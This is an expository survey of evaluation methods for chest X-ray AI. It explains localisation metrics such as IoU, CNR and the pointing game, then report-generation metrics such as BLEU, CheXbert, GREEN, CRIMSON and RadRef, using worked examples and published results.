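If a model draws a box of the right size but half a box-width too far to the left, the overlap is half a box and the union is one and a half boxes, so the IoU is 1/3. Some papers instead report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two boxes' areas. For the same box, Dice is 0.5.

Many evaluators then count a box as correct if its IoU reaches a set threshold. The shifted box passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.5. They can then calculate precision and recall for the boxes, or rank the boxes by confidence and calculate average precision for each finding. The mean across findings is called mean average precision (mAP).

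A model can lead on mean IoU without leading on mAP. On 169 images from MS-CXR, Müller and colleagues report a mean IoU of 53.5% for TransVG, a model trained on boxes for this task, and 47.5% for ChEX. The mAP scores are nearly equal, at 44.1% for TransVG and 44.5% for ChEX.

IoU penalises the same placement error more heavily for small findings. If a model places a box 2 cm too far to one side, the IoU is 0.75 for a heart box 14 cm wide (12 cm of overlap out of 16) and 0.20 for a nodule box 3 cm wide. The shape of the finding also affects the score. A pneumothorax often forms a thin crescent along the chest wall. If the crescent fills a fifth of its reference box, a heatmap that traces it perfectly has an IoU of 0.20 with that box, while a cruder map that fills the box scores much higher.

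### How far radiologists' boxes agree

Radiologists also draw different boxes for the same finding. For *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026), seven physicians with radiology training drew 3,420 boxes on pairs of earlier and later X-rays. Radiologists then drew new boxes for cases they had not annotated, without seeing the original labels. Over 497 matched cases, the mean IoU between the two readers was 0.43. About 70% of the matched boxes reached an IoU of 0.3, and 39% reached 0.5.

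If one radiologist's boxes served as the reference at a threshold of 0.5, the other radiologist would be wrong 61% of the time. This figure may understate the disagreement, because Prakash and colleagues paired each box with the one that overlapped it best. They conclude that the readers marked the same region but disagreed about its extent, which is expected when the edges of an opacity are hard to see. Agreement was highest for enlarged hearts, at about 0.70, and lowest for consolidation on the earlier images and pneumothorax on the later ones, both at about 0.31.

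An IoU threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for hearts, but for most other findings 0.3 is closer to what a second radiologist achieves. A model with a mean IoU above 0.43 isn't necessarily better than a radiologist, because a model trained on one team's boxes can learn that team's habits, such as how much margin they leave around an opacity. TransVG's 53.5% also comes from a different dataset.

### Contrast-to-noise ratio

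The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) uses the heatmap's values directly, without a threshold. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the values inside and outside the box, it is

$$\text{CNR} = \frac{\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{in} + \sigma^2_{out}}}$$

The original evaluation on MS-CXR used the absolute value of the CNR numerator, so a model that highlights the wrong region can score as well as one that highlights the right region. For example, if a heatmap has a mean of 0.2 inside the box and 0.6 outside, with both variances at 0.04, the signed CNR is −0.4/√0.08 = −1.41. The absolute CNR is +1.41, the same as for a heatmap with the two means swapped.

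Seo, Shin and colleagues (2023) calculated both versions on MS-CXR in *ELVIS*. ELVIS is their own model. The first row is a control whose image and text encoders had never been trained together.

| Model | Signed CNR | Absolute CNR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | 0.118 | 0.370 |
| CLIP, trained on chest X-rays | −0.120 | 0.340 |
| ConVIRT | −0.015 | 0.434 |
| LoVT | 0.006 | 0.366 |
| ELVIS | 1.117 | 1.150 |

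The separate encoders have no learned link between words and image regions, yet their absolute CNR is 0.370. If a meaningless heatmap has a CNR of +0.4 on half the images and −0.4 on the other half, its signed average is zero and its absolute average is 0.4. An absolute CNR of about 0.4 is therefore close to what a model that cannot localise would get. Absolute CNR also gives a misleading ranking, since ConVIRT scores higher than the separate encoders on absolute CNR but lower on signed CNR.

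ELVIS clearly localises better than the other four models. Its lead over BioViL-L, a version of the model introduced with MS-CXR, is less certain. Seo and colleagues had only the published absolute CNR for BioViL-L, which was 1.142 compared with 1.150 for ELVIS. They warn that this comparison is unreliable because the two models' heatmaps have different resolutions. For pleural effusion, BioViL-L scores much higher than ELVIS, at 1.50 compared with 0.68.

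For models that localise well, the sign makes little difference. In Vilouras and colleagues' test, BioViL-T, a later version of BioViL, averaged 1.38 without the sign and 1.33 with it. On pneumothorax, however, the diffusion model scored 0.46 without the sign and −0.08 with it. Its pixel-level AUC for pneumothorax, the chance that a random pixel inside the box scores higher than one outside, was 49.5%, no better than chance. Vilouras and colleagues suggest that pneumothorax is difficult because it appears as a dark area, while the other findings are bright.

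Even the signed CNR can overstate how clear a heatmap is, because it depends on the variances. A map with a mean of 0.51 inside the box and 0.50 outside has a CNR of 1 if both variances are 0.00005, even though the difference in means would be invisible on a normal colour scale.

### How the protocol moves the score

OmniFM-DR, a generative model that predicts boxes, has a mean IoU on MS-CXR of 46.2% in Müller and colleagues' comparison and 14.8% in Vilouras and colleagues'. The first group used 169 images and the second used 1,158 image-phrase pairs, but neither group explains the gap. The effects of other protocol choices are easier to trace.

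Suppose a reference box covers 10% of an image. The marked region contains the whole box at the first four thresholds below and lies inside the box at the last.

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image marked | 60% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| IoU | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The original MS-CXR protocol averages over these five thresholds, which gives 0.46. An evaluator who chose the best threshold would report 0.80 for the same heatmap.

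*Generate to Ground* (Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz, 2025) reports that its diffusion model roughly doubles the mean IoU of earlier contrastive models on MS-CXR, with 0.54 compared with 0.27 for BioViL and 0.28 for BioViL-L. Differences in thresholding probably explain much of this gain. Nützel and colleagues made their masks by fitting a Gaussian mixture to each heatmap, which sets a separate cut-off for each image, whereas the BioViL scores come from the original BioViL paper, which averaged over thresholds. On the CNR, which needs no threshold, the lead over BioViL-L is much smaller, at 1.21 to 1.14.

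The same comparison includes an older diffusion model that uses a general-purpose text encoder. Its mean IoU of 0.41 is well above BioViL's, but its CNR of 0.72 is well below BioViL's 1.03. Some of the apparent gain in IoU must therefore come from how the masks were made.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold more directly by calculating each model's Dice at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at the best threshold between 0 and 1. Choosing the best threshold raised Dice by 11.8 points for DeViDe, 5.9 for CARZero and 0.4 for BiomedCLIP. They recommend reporting both scores. Finding the best threshold requires the reference boxes, so the higher score shows what a heatmap could achieve with tuning, and a user without boxes would get the lower one.

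A coarse heatmap grid limits how well a model can score on small findings. If a nodule's box covers 0.25% of the image and the model marks the correct cell of a 7 × 7 grid as a solid block, the IoU is only 0.12. Upsampling with smooth interpolation creates a narrower peak and can raise the score. It can also affect the pointing game, because all the pixels in a solid block are tied for highest and the result depends on which one the software picks. Vilouras and colleagues upsampled every model's heatmap to the original image size in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but they did not measure the effect of upsampling separately.

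Some radiologists draw tighter boxes than others. If a model's boxes are centred correctly but 1.5 times too wide and too high, each has an IoU of 0.44 and misses the 0.5 threshold. Shrinking them all by the same factor would make them perfect. For each dataset, Müller and colleagues adjusted the box scale of ChEX and of every model they compared it with. Rescaling is fair if the evaluator chooses the scale on separate validation images and does so for every model, but the result is no longer strictly zero-shot.

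In *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma to answer questions about X-rays and give box coordinates. Their reported mean IoU of 0.615 covers only true positives, which are predicted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3. The mean over all predicted boxes was 0.133, and the model found only 9% of the 5,471 reference boxes.

The model's mean score for true positives before fine-tuning is listed as 0.036, which is impossible because a true positive must score at least 0.3. Its mean over all predictions is also 0.036, so the comparable gain is the rise in the mean over all predictions, from 0.036 to 0.133.

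*A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen, 2025) reports two mean IoUs for the same phrase-grounding model on the same X-rays: 50.5% averaged over phrases, and 36.2% in a table by finding. The paper describes the second as an average over findings, but it is close to an average weighted by the number of labels. The plain mean of the 14 findings in the table is 28.4%. Enlarged hearts have an IoU of 77% and make up 165 of the 1,184 labels, so any weighting that favours common findings raises the score.

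MS-CXR has the same problem. The paper that introduced it describes its eight findings as roughly balanced, but Vilouras and colleagues count 333 pairs for cardiomegaly and only 44 for edema. Their diffusion model has a slightly higher mean IoU than BioViL-T over the eight findings, 22.8% to 21.9%. Without cardiomegaly, the finding whose position varies least, BioViL-T leads 21.7% to 20.8%.

Papers also use different versions and subsets of MS-CXR. Seo and colleagues count 1,162 pairs, while Lian and colleagues test on a subset of 167 images. Some models may have trained on the test images, since MS-CXR is part of MIMIC-CXR.

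### A control for the usual position

Phrase-grounding tests normally include only images where the finding is present, so the model has to locate an effusion, for example, but not decide whether there is one. Effusions usually collect at the bottom of the lungs. Müller and colleagues prompted ChEX with findings that the image did not show and looked at where it drew boxes. The boxes for cardiomegaly usually fell on the heart, those for pleural effusion in the lower lungs and those for pneumothorax in the upper lungs. They consider this a sensible bias to have learned, but it also means that a correct box on a positive image may depend little on that particular image.

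A simple control would measure how much the usual position is worth.

1. For each finding, collect reference boxes from images outside the test set and scale them to a common image size.
2. For each pixel, calculate the share of boxes that contain it. This gives one heatmap per finding.
3. Use that heatmap for every test image, and score it with the same thresholds and averaging as the model.
4. Report the model's lead over this control for each finding separately.

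For a model that predicts boxes, the control can be a single box with the median coordinates. Many phrases name the side or the lobe, so phrase grounding needs a second version of the control, with separate heatmaps for "left effusion" and "right effusion". Otherwise the model would get credit for information already in the phrase.

Nützel and colleagues ran a similar test, giving their diffusion model only the phrase and random noise, with no X-ray from the patient. Its heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.45 on MS-CXR, compared with 0.52 when the model received the X-ray. The X-ray made more difference to the CNR, raising it from 0.77 to 1.23. The phrases may have named the side or lobe, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing a finding's usual position, but the model achieved most of its IoU without the patient's X-ray.

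The heatmap made without an X-ray also scored well above the 0.27 that Nützel and colleagues copied for BioViL, which did receive the image. This shows that a mean IoU is hard to interpret without a control scored under the same protocol. The two scores come from masks made in different ways, so they aren't evidence that BioViL ignores the image.

The control tests only whether the marked region depends on the patient. To test whether the model used that region to reach its answer, researchers cover the region and run the model again.

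### From saliency maps to XBench

Before vision-language models, researchers mostly obtained heatmaps from image classifiers, using saliency methods that estimate which pixels influenced the output. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with regions that radiologists had marked. Luo and colleagues report that the study found large gaps between the two, and that saliency methods often failed on small findings. Its dataset, CheXlocalize, is now a test set for vision-language models.

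XBench applies the same kind of test to seven contrastive models. CLIP learned from general internet images, BiomedCLIP from figures in scientific articles, and the other five from chest X-rays. Luo and colleagues ran them without fine-tuning on seven datasets, covering 36 findings and 12,601 cases. They used each model's recommended prompt style and obtained heatmaps from patch similarities or cross-attention. The table gives pointing-game scores and, for the RSNA Pneumonia set, the IoU at the best threshold, all in percent.

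| Model | RSNA Pneumonia | RSNA Pneumonia, IoU | ChestXDet10 | CheXlocalize | VinDr-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 12.6 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| MAVL | 29.3 | 11.9 | 26.1 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| MedKLIP | 42.8 | 21.3 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 40.1 |
| KAD | 70.1 | 28.1 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 18.4 | 43.6 |
| DeViDe | 70.8 | 26.5 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 49.2 |
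| CARZero | 83.7 | 36.5 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 39.1 | 61.6 |

CLIP and BiomedCLIP have the same IoU for pneumonia, 11.97%, probably because the best threshold for both marked the whole image. If so, the IoU is the box's share of the image, and a random point would hit a pneumonia box about 12% of the time. BiomedCLIP's heatmap peaks hit the box 12.6% of the time, which would be about chance, and CLIP's hit it 7.4% of the time, which would be below chance. Judged by IoU, MAVL's heatmaps are no better than marking the whole image, although their peaks hit the box more than twice as often as chance.

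CARZero leads on every dataset, but even at the best threshold its IoU is only 15.5% on CheXlocalize and 22.3% on VinDr-CXR. It localises large findings much better than small ones. On CheXlocalize it hit 86.6% of enlarged hearts, 18.2% of pneumothoraces and none of the fractures.

Luo and colleagues also found that models with a higher classification AUC localised better, with an R² of 0.92. This is weaker support for using the AUC as a stand-in for localisation than it seems, because a high R² is easy to reach with only seven models, two of which are general-purpose models far below the rest. The relationship often did not hold for individual findings. In the same study, models classified pneumothorax, calcification and nodules well on VinDr-CXR, but CARZero's pointing-game scores for them were only 33%, 26% and 38%.

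Some of the averages depend on very few images. On VinDr-CXR, CARZero scored 100% for clavicle fracture and every other model scored zero, which suggests that only one or two images had the finding. This adds nearly five points to CARZero's average over 21 findings. On the COVID-19 dataset, all the pointing-game scores are multiples of 1/32, so the set probably had 32 images. DeViDe's heatmap peaked inside the box in only one of them, but its IoU on the dataset was the second highest of the seven models. Its heatmaps must have covered roughly the right area with their peaks just outside it.

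Lian and colleagues report higher scores than XBench for the same models on ChestXDet10: 54.3% for CARZero, 48.1% for MedKLIP and 39.1% for KAD. MedKLIP is clearly ahead of KAD in their results but slightly behind it in XBench. Image resolution, prompts and upsampling could all contribute to these differences, and neither paper isolates their effects. Scores from the two papers should not go in the same ranking.

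In Lian and colleagues' comparison, localisation improved most on small findings. CoNNS hit 63.6% of nodules and 40.8% of fractures, compared with 28.6% and 18.4% for CARZero. Chance and a finding's usual position can explain little of these gains, since nodules and fractures are small and can appear in many places. On consolidation, a larger finding, CoNNS scored 74.4%, lower than CARZero's 82.4%.

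## How generated reports are scored

To score a generated report, the evaluator usually compares it with the reference, the report a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. The available metrics compare different things, such as words, labels, findings or errors, and they can rank the same two reports in opposite orders. Suppose the reference is "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." Two models produce these candidates:

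- Candidate A: "No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion."
- Candidate B: "Trace fluid at the left base, no collapsed lung."

Candidate A puts the fluid on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to drain the wrong half of the chest. Candidate B is close to correct but uses different words.

### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference. If pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that the reference contains, then

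$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

The brevity penalty BP is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. Ignoring punctuation, candidate A matches five of six single words and three of five word pairs, so its BLEU-2 is √(0.83 × 0.60) = 0.71. It matches no four-word sequence, so its BLEU-4 is 0 unless the software smooths the zero. Candidate B matches two of nine words ("left" and "no") and no pairs, so its BLEU-2 is 0.

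ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both reports in the same order, with gaps allowed. For candidate A, this series has five words, which gives an F1 of 0.83. Candidate B has "left" and "no" in the opposite order from the reference, so the series has one word and the F1 is 0.13.

BERTScore allows for synonyms. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the sentence around it, and the metric pairs each word with the one in the other report whose vector is most similar. Candidate B can get some credit for "fluid" because its vector resembles the one for "effusion". But "left" and "right" also occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are similar too. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite real reports with one change at a time. On ten pairs with a harmful error in a finding's location, BERTScore averaged 99.5 out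 of 100.

### CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ

CheXbert F1 compares the labels that the CheXbert labeller gives to the two reports. Candidate A and the reference are both positive for pleural effusion, negative for pneumothorax and blank for everything else. All 14 labels match because none records which side a finding is on. On Li and colleagues' ten location errors, CheXbert F1 averaged 99.9. Candidate B's score depends on whether the labeller classifies "fluid" as an effusion and "collapsed lung" as a pneumothorax rather than atelectasis.

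Papers use the name "CheXbert F1" for several different calculations. *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a positive F1, which counts only positive labels, and a separate negative F1 for findings that the report rules out. Some evaluators average the F1 scores of the individual findings (macro F1), while others pool all the labels first (micro F1). *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a micro F1 of 0.655 and a macro F1 of 0.182 for the same reports on OpenI, also called IU X-ray.

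The choice of findings also varies. Jiang and colleagues' "top five" includes pneumothorax and pneumonia, whereas the five labels in *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) include atelectasis and cardiomegaly instead.

Per-report F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) when neither the generated report nor the reference has a positive label, as with normal studies. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) sets F1 to 1 in these cases. If 40 of 100 pairs have no positive labels and the other 60 average 0.50, the overall score is 0.70 with this convention, 0.30 if undefined scores are set to 0, and 0.50 if they are dropped. Only 12 of the paper's 970 pairs were affected, but the choice could matter much more on OpenI, which consists mostly of normal studies.

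RadGraph F1 compares more detail, using a program to extract each report's observations and anatomical terms (its entities) and the relations between them. The reference has five entities: an absent pneumothorax, "small", "left", "pleural" and a present effusion. It has three relations: "small" describes the effusion, the effusion is in the pleural space, and "left" gives the side. Candidate A shares four entities and two relations, for F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.67. Their average, one common version of the metric, is 0.73. Candidate B shares only "left", and its average is about 0.09. RadGraph F1 penalises the wrong side, but it penalises the rewording far more.

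RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, a CheXbert comparison and RadGraph F1 in a regression that predicts how many errors a radiologist would count. Lower scores are better. Candidate A would probably score better than candidate B because it has better word and graph scores, which go into the regression.

Many papers report 1/RadCliQ so that higher is better. Jeong and colleagues avoid the reciprocal because it is unstable when RadCliQ is near zero. Suppose model X scores 0.1 and 1.9 on two reports and model Y scores 0.9 on both. Y has the better mean RadCliQ, 0.9 to 1.0, but averaging the reciprocals ranks X first, 5.3 to 1.1.

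### Language models as judges

GREEN uses a language model to list the findings that match and to count clinically significant errors. It has six error categories: false findings, missed findings, wrong location, wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison with an earlier study. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

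Candidate A has one match and one error, so it scores 0.50. If the language model treats "trace" and "small" as equivalent for the patient's care, Candidate B has two matches and scores 1.

RadFact, introduced with the report model MAIRA-2, splits the candidate and reference reports into phrases that each describe one finding. A language model then checks whether each candidate phrase follows from the reference and whether each reference phrase follows from the candidate. For candidate A, one of two phrases is supported in each direction. RadFact doesn't weight findings by severity, so missing a pneumothorax lowers the score as much as missing an old rib fracture. A strict judge model might reject candidate B's "trace fluid" because the reference describes a small effusion.

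Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight findings by urgency: 1 for urgent, 0.5 for findings that change the patient's care but can wait, 0.25 for minor ones and 0 for expected ones. The language model takes the patient's age and the reason for the examination into account. Calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 but not at 25. A correctly reported finding of weight w earns w. If the details contain significant errors with total weight E, it earns w × w/(w + E). The score is

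$$S = \frac{\text{credit earned} - \text{weight of false findings}}{\text{weight of all abnormal findings in the reference}}$$

If the effusion has a weight of 0.5, candidate A earns 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25 and scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. Candidate B scores 1. If candidate B also falsely reported a tension pneumothorax (weight 1), S would be (0.5 − 1)/0.5 = −1. CRIMSON rescales negative scores to keep them above −1, so this one becomes −0.33.

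CRIMSON leaves out normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down. This makes the score less dependent on style, but a report is not penalized for omitting "no pneumothorax" even when the doctor had asked about one. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the normal findings and rates each by the question it answers. The method extracts the findings from each report, matches them, and grades the differences. It then counts the significant errors, giving one for candidate A if the judge rates the effusion as notable and none for candidate B.

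Radiologists can check each error that RadMatch reports because it can be traced to a pair of findings. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, 12 of them chest X-rays. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches but only 75 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had classified as significant.

### RadRef, a score without a reference

When a hospital uses a model to draft a report, there is no reference report to compare it with. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the draft with the X-ray itself. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, estimates the probability, I, of each of 69 findings. It answers both "Is the finding present?" and "Is the chest free of it?", and *RadRef* averages the two results to correct for a tendency to answer yes. A second model describes the image five times without being asked about any finding, and repeated mentions of a finding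 can raise its estimated probability.

Each statement in the report then earns a score.

| What the report does | Score | Effusion, I = 0.80 | Pneumothorax, I = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the finding | I − 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.73 |
| Denies the finding | 0.25 − I | −0.55 | +0.23 |
| Does not mention it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RadRef weights these scores by relevance to the indication and by the certainty of the estimate, adds them up, and divides the total by a scale based on the best possible score for that X-ray. A finding missing from both the draft and the radiologist's report can still lower the score.

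The 69 findings do not specify side or severity. If the software recognises "collapsed lung" as pneumothorax, candidates A and B get the same score. RadRef also depends on how well MedGemma reads the X-ray, and it could favour report models that make the same mistakes as MedGemma.

The table summarises the worked example. The scores in the last five rows assume that the language models judge each statement as a radiologist would.

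| Metric | Candidate A (wrong side) | Candidate B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| CheXbert labels | All match | Depends on the labeller |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1 |
| RadFact | Half the phrases | All the phrases |
| CRIMSON | 0.50 | 1 |
| RadMatch | 1 significant error | 0 |
| RadRef | Same as B | Same as A |

### Kendall's tau and ReXVal

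Researchers validate a report metric by checking whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. The usual measure is Kendall's τ. Take every pair of reports, and let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the radiologists put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Suppose radiologists find 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors in four reports, and the metric scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Most papers use τ_b, which adjusts for ties.

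The standard test of a scoring metric is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 MIMIC-CXR studies. The candidates are real reports about other patients rather than model outputs, and were retrieved because they scored highly against the reference on one of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 or a CheXbert comparison. The metric RadMatch reaches a τ of 0.79 on ReXVal, compared with 0.81 between the radiologists.

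One weakness of ReXVal is that a metric's performance depends on how the candidates were chosen. In Baharoon and colleagues' analysis, BLEU has a τ of 0.52 on the candidates that BLEU selected and 0.13 on those that RadGraph F1 selected.

ReXVal also mixes easy and difficult patients. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone has a τ of 0.55 with the number of errors, since longer reports leave more room for error. A metric can therefore get a good τ partly by reflecting how complicated the patient is. Schwartz and colleagues removed this effect by comparing only reports for the same X-ray, counting false and missed findings as errors.

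| Metric | τ, same X-ray | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.48 | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 0.40 | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 0.36 | 72.6% |
| RadRef | 0.35 | 73.1% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.28 | 65.3% |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.15 | 59.3% |
| BERTScore | 0.13 | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.00 | 50.2% |
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | 45.1% |

The percentages leave out pairs that a metric scores as equal. RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 62% of pairs, and counting each tie as half correct lowers its result from 73.1% to 64.3%. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are no better than chance at choosing the better of two reports for the same patient.

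The radiologists' counts are also less consistent than the 0.81 suggests, since radiologists can agree that one report is worse than another without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between pairs of ReXVal radiologists for each type of error. The highest was 0.55, for significant false findings, and many for insignificant errors were near zero.

### Tests with model-written reports

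Later datasets include reports that models wrote.

| Dataset | Candidates | Radiologists' judgment | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 real reports about other patients | All errors | RadMatch, 0.79 |
| RadPref | 200, including model-written, edited and randomly chosen reports | Significant errors | RadMatch, 0.63 |
| RadEvalExpert | 624 from three report models | Significant errors | RadMatch, 0.52 |
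| RadEvalX | 100 from one report model | All errors | QAScore, 0.39 |

The RadMatch results come from Corbière and colleagues. The RadEvalX result comes from *ReportQA* (2026), which introduces QAScore, a metric based on questions and answers about the report. The RadEvalX comparison does not include RadMatch.

RadMatch's lead is larger on RadEvalExpert than on ReXVal. Its τ of 0.52 on RadEvalExpert is more than twice that of the best earlier metric. Its τ on ReXVal is higher, at 0.79, but that figure is for all errors and the RadEvalExpert figure is for significant ones, so the drop does not necessarily mean that model-written reports are harder to judge. On Corbière and colleagues' own set of body CT reports, two radiologists agreed with a τ of 0.69 on all errors but only 0.40 on significant ones, so a metric can hardly be expected to agree closely with radiologists on significant errors.

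When Corbière and colleagues asked RadMatch's language model directly for the number of significant errors, its agreement with radiologists (τ) was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, slightly higher than RadMatch's scores. RadMatch's agreement with radiologists therefore doesn't depend on splitting the task into steps, though the steps make the count easier to check. The choice of language model mattered little among larger models, but a small medical model with 4 billion parameters reached only 0.38 on RadEvalExpert.

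Developers often design the tests on which their own metric does best. Baharoon and colleagues, who developed CRIMSON, also built RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which three radiologists agreed on the right ranking. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, and GREEN, the next best metric, ranked 10 correctly. Several of RadJudge's ten categories, such as sensitivity to the patient's age and the handling of normal findings, match design choices that distinguish CRIMSON from the other metrics. The result shows that CRIMSON works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that CRIMSON is better on ordinary reports.

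Li and colleagues wrote 400 pairs of original and altered text, half with a harmful change and half with a harmless one, and clinicians checked each pair. A good metric should give the harmful changes much lower scores than the harmless ones.

| Metric | Mean score, harmful changes | Mean score, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
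| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Most of the metrics gave harmful changes higher scores than harmless ones. This is partly because Li and colleagues kept most of the text around a harmful change but often cut it around a harmless one, which left fewer matching words. GREEN did best on the location errors, with an average of 66.6, but overall it barely distinguished harmful from harmless changes.

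### Reader studies from November 2026

In three studies from November 2026, radiologists judged reports by current models. In the first, Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists count false findings and omissions in 50 MAIRA-2 reports, 50 LLaVA-Rad reports and the 100 matching originals. The table covers the 100 generated reports and gives the percentage of pairs of reports that each metric ranked in the same order as each radiologist. Chance agreement is 50%.

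| Metric | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.8 | 76.0 | 63.1 | 49.2 |
| RadFact | 57.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| GREEN | 51.6 | 58.7 | 61.0 | 53.4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 48.5 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 51.6 |
| RadRef | 50.1 | 51.9 | 64.1 | 53.0 |
| The other reader | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.6 | 62.7 |

CRIMSON was clearly the best at ranking reports by false findings. For omissions, five metrics were within four points of each other against the first reader, and no metric was significantly better than chance against the second. Schwartz and colleagues emphasise that no metric significantly outperformed RadRef on omissions. The study could not have detected a modest difference, because it had only 100 reports and the readers often disagreed.

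RadRef can also compare a generated report with the radiologist's own, which a metric that uses the radiologist's report as its reference cannot do fairly. It ranked the two reports in the same order as the readers did in 63% of the studies. For omissions, its τ with the readers was 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the two readers.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues used MedGemma-27B to write ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. Two radiologists compared the reports with the images in 12 categories, judging whether each category mattered for the patient and whether the report was right about it. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every category that mattered, and 39.4% of the 970 passed. The researchers then averaged the results for each patient and calculated Spearman correlations with the automatic metrics.

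| Metric | Correlation with radiologists' judgment |
|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.27 |
| CheXbert positive F1 | −0.13 |

The 95% interval for CheXbert runs from −0.34 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with no relation. GREEN's 0.70 is the best result, but it is averaged over ten reports, so it doesn't show whether GREEN scores the better reports among those ten higher. GREEN may mostly be measuring which patients' X-rays are easy to describe.

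Mondal and colleagues had a radiologist rate 100 reports from their own model for risk to the patient. Forty-eight posed an immediate risk, for example by missing a pneumothorax, and 35 posed a long-term risk. Seventeen posed both, and 34 posed no risk. A second radiologist gave the same rating to only 55 of the 100, a kappa of 0.30. Many of the risks involved tubes, lines and pacemakers. When the first radiologist ignored such devices, 50 reports posed no risk.

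### Faults in the reference report

The reference report can contain errors. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, the radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable by the same rules. As with report-derived labels, most metrics lower a model's score for correctly reporting a finding that the reference omits.

In one of Mondal and colleagues' examples, the generated report missed a newly inserted PICC line that the radiologist had described, but it mentioned a pacemaker that was visible on the X-ray and absent from the radiologist's report. A metric that uses the radiologist's report as the reference would count the pacemaker as an error. Both reports also began "as compared to the previous radiograph", and BLEU gives credit for those matching words even though the model had received no earlier X-ray.

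A single X-ray doesn't show whether an effusion is new, but a model that receives only the current image loses points for leaving out such comparisons and may learn to invent them. Jiang and colleagues measure the share of content that a model could not infer from the image, such as references to earlier studies or conversations with doctors. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this share was 0.59 on MIMIC-CXR with a basic prompt and 0.36 when the prompt included instructions about the medical conditions. A low share doesn't always mean the report is good. Llama 3.2 scored 0.05, probably because it wrote little more than a list of conditions, most of them wrong.

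A model designed to use a patient's earlier imaging studies can do much worse without them. MAIRA-2 had a RadGraph F1 of 0.346 in its original evaluation and 0.110 when Mondal and colleagues ran it without the earlier studies. The two tests used different subsets of MIMIC-CXR, so the missing input may not explain the whole drop.

The style of a correct reference report can still favour one model over another. Jeong and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for example by shortening the normal findings or changing the terminology. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and found that only six differed in a way that could affect treatment.

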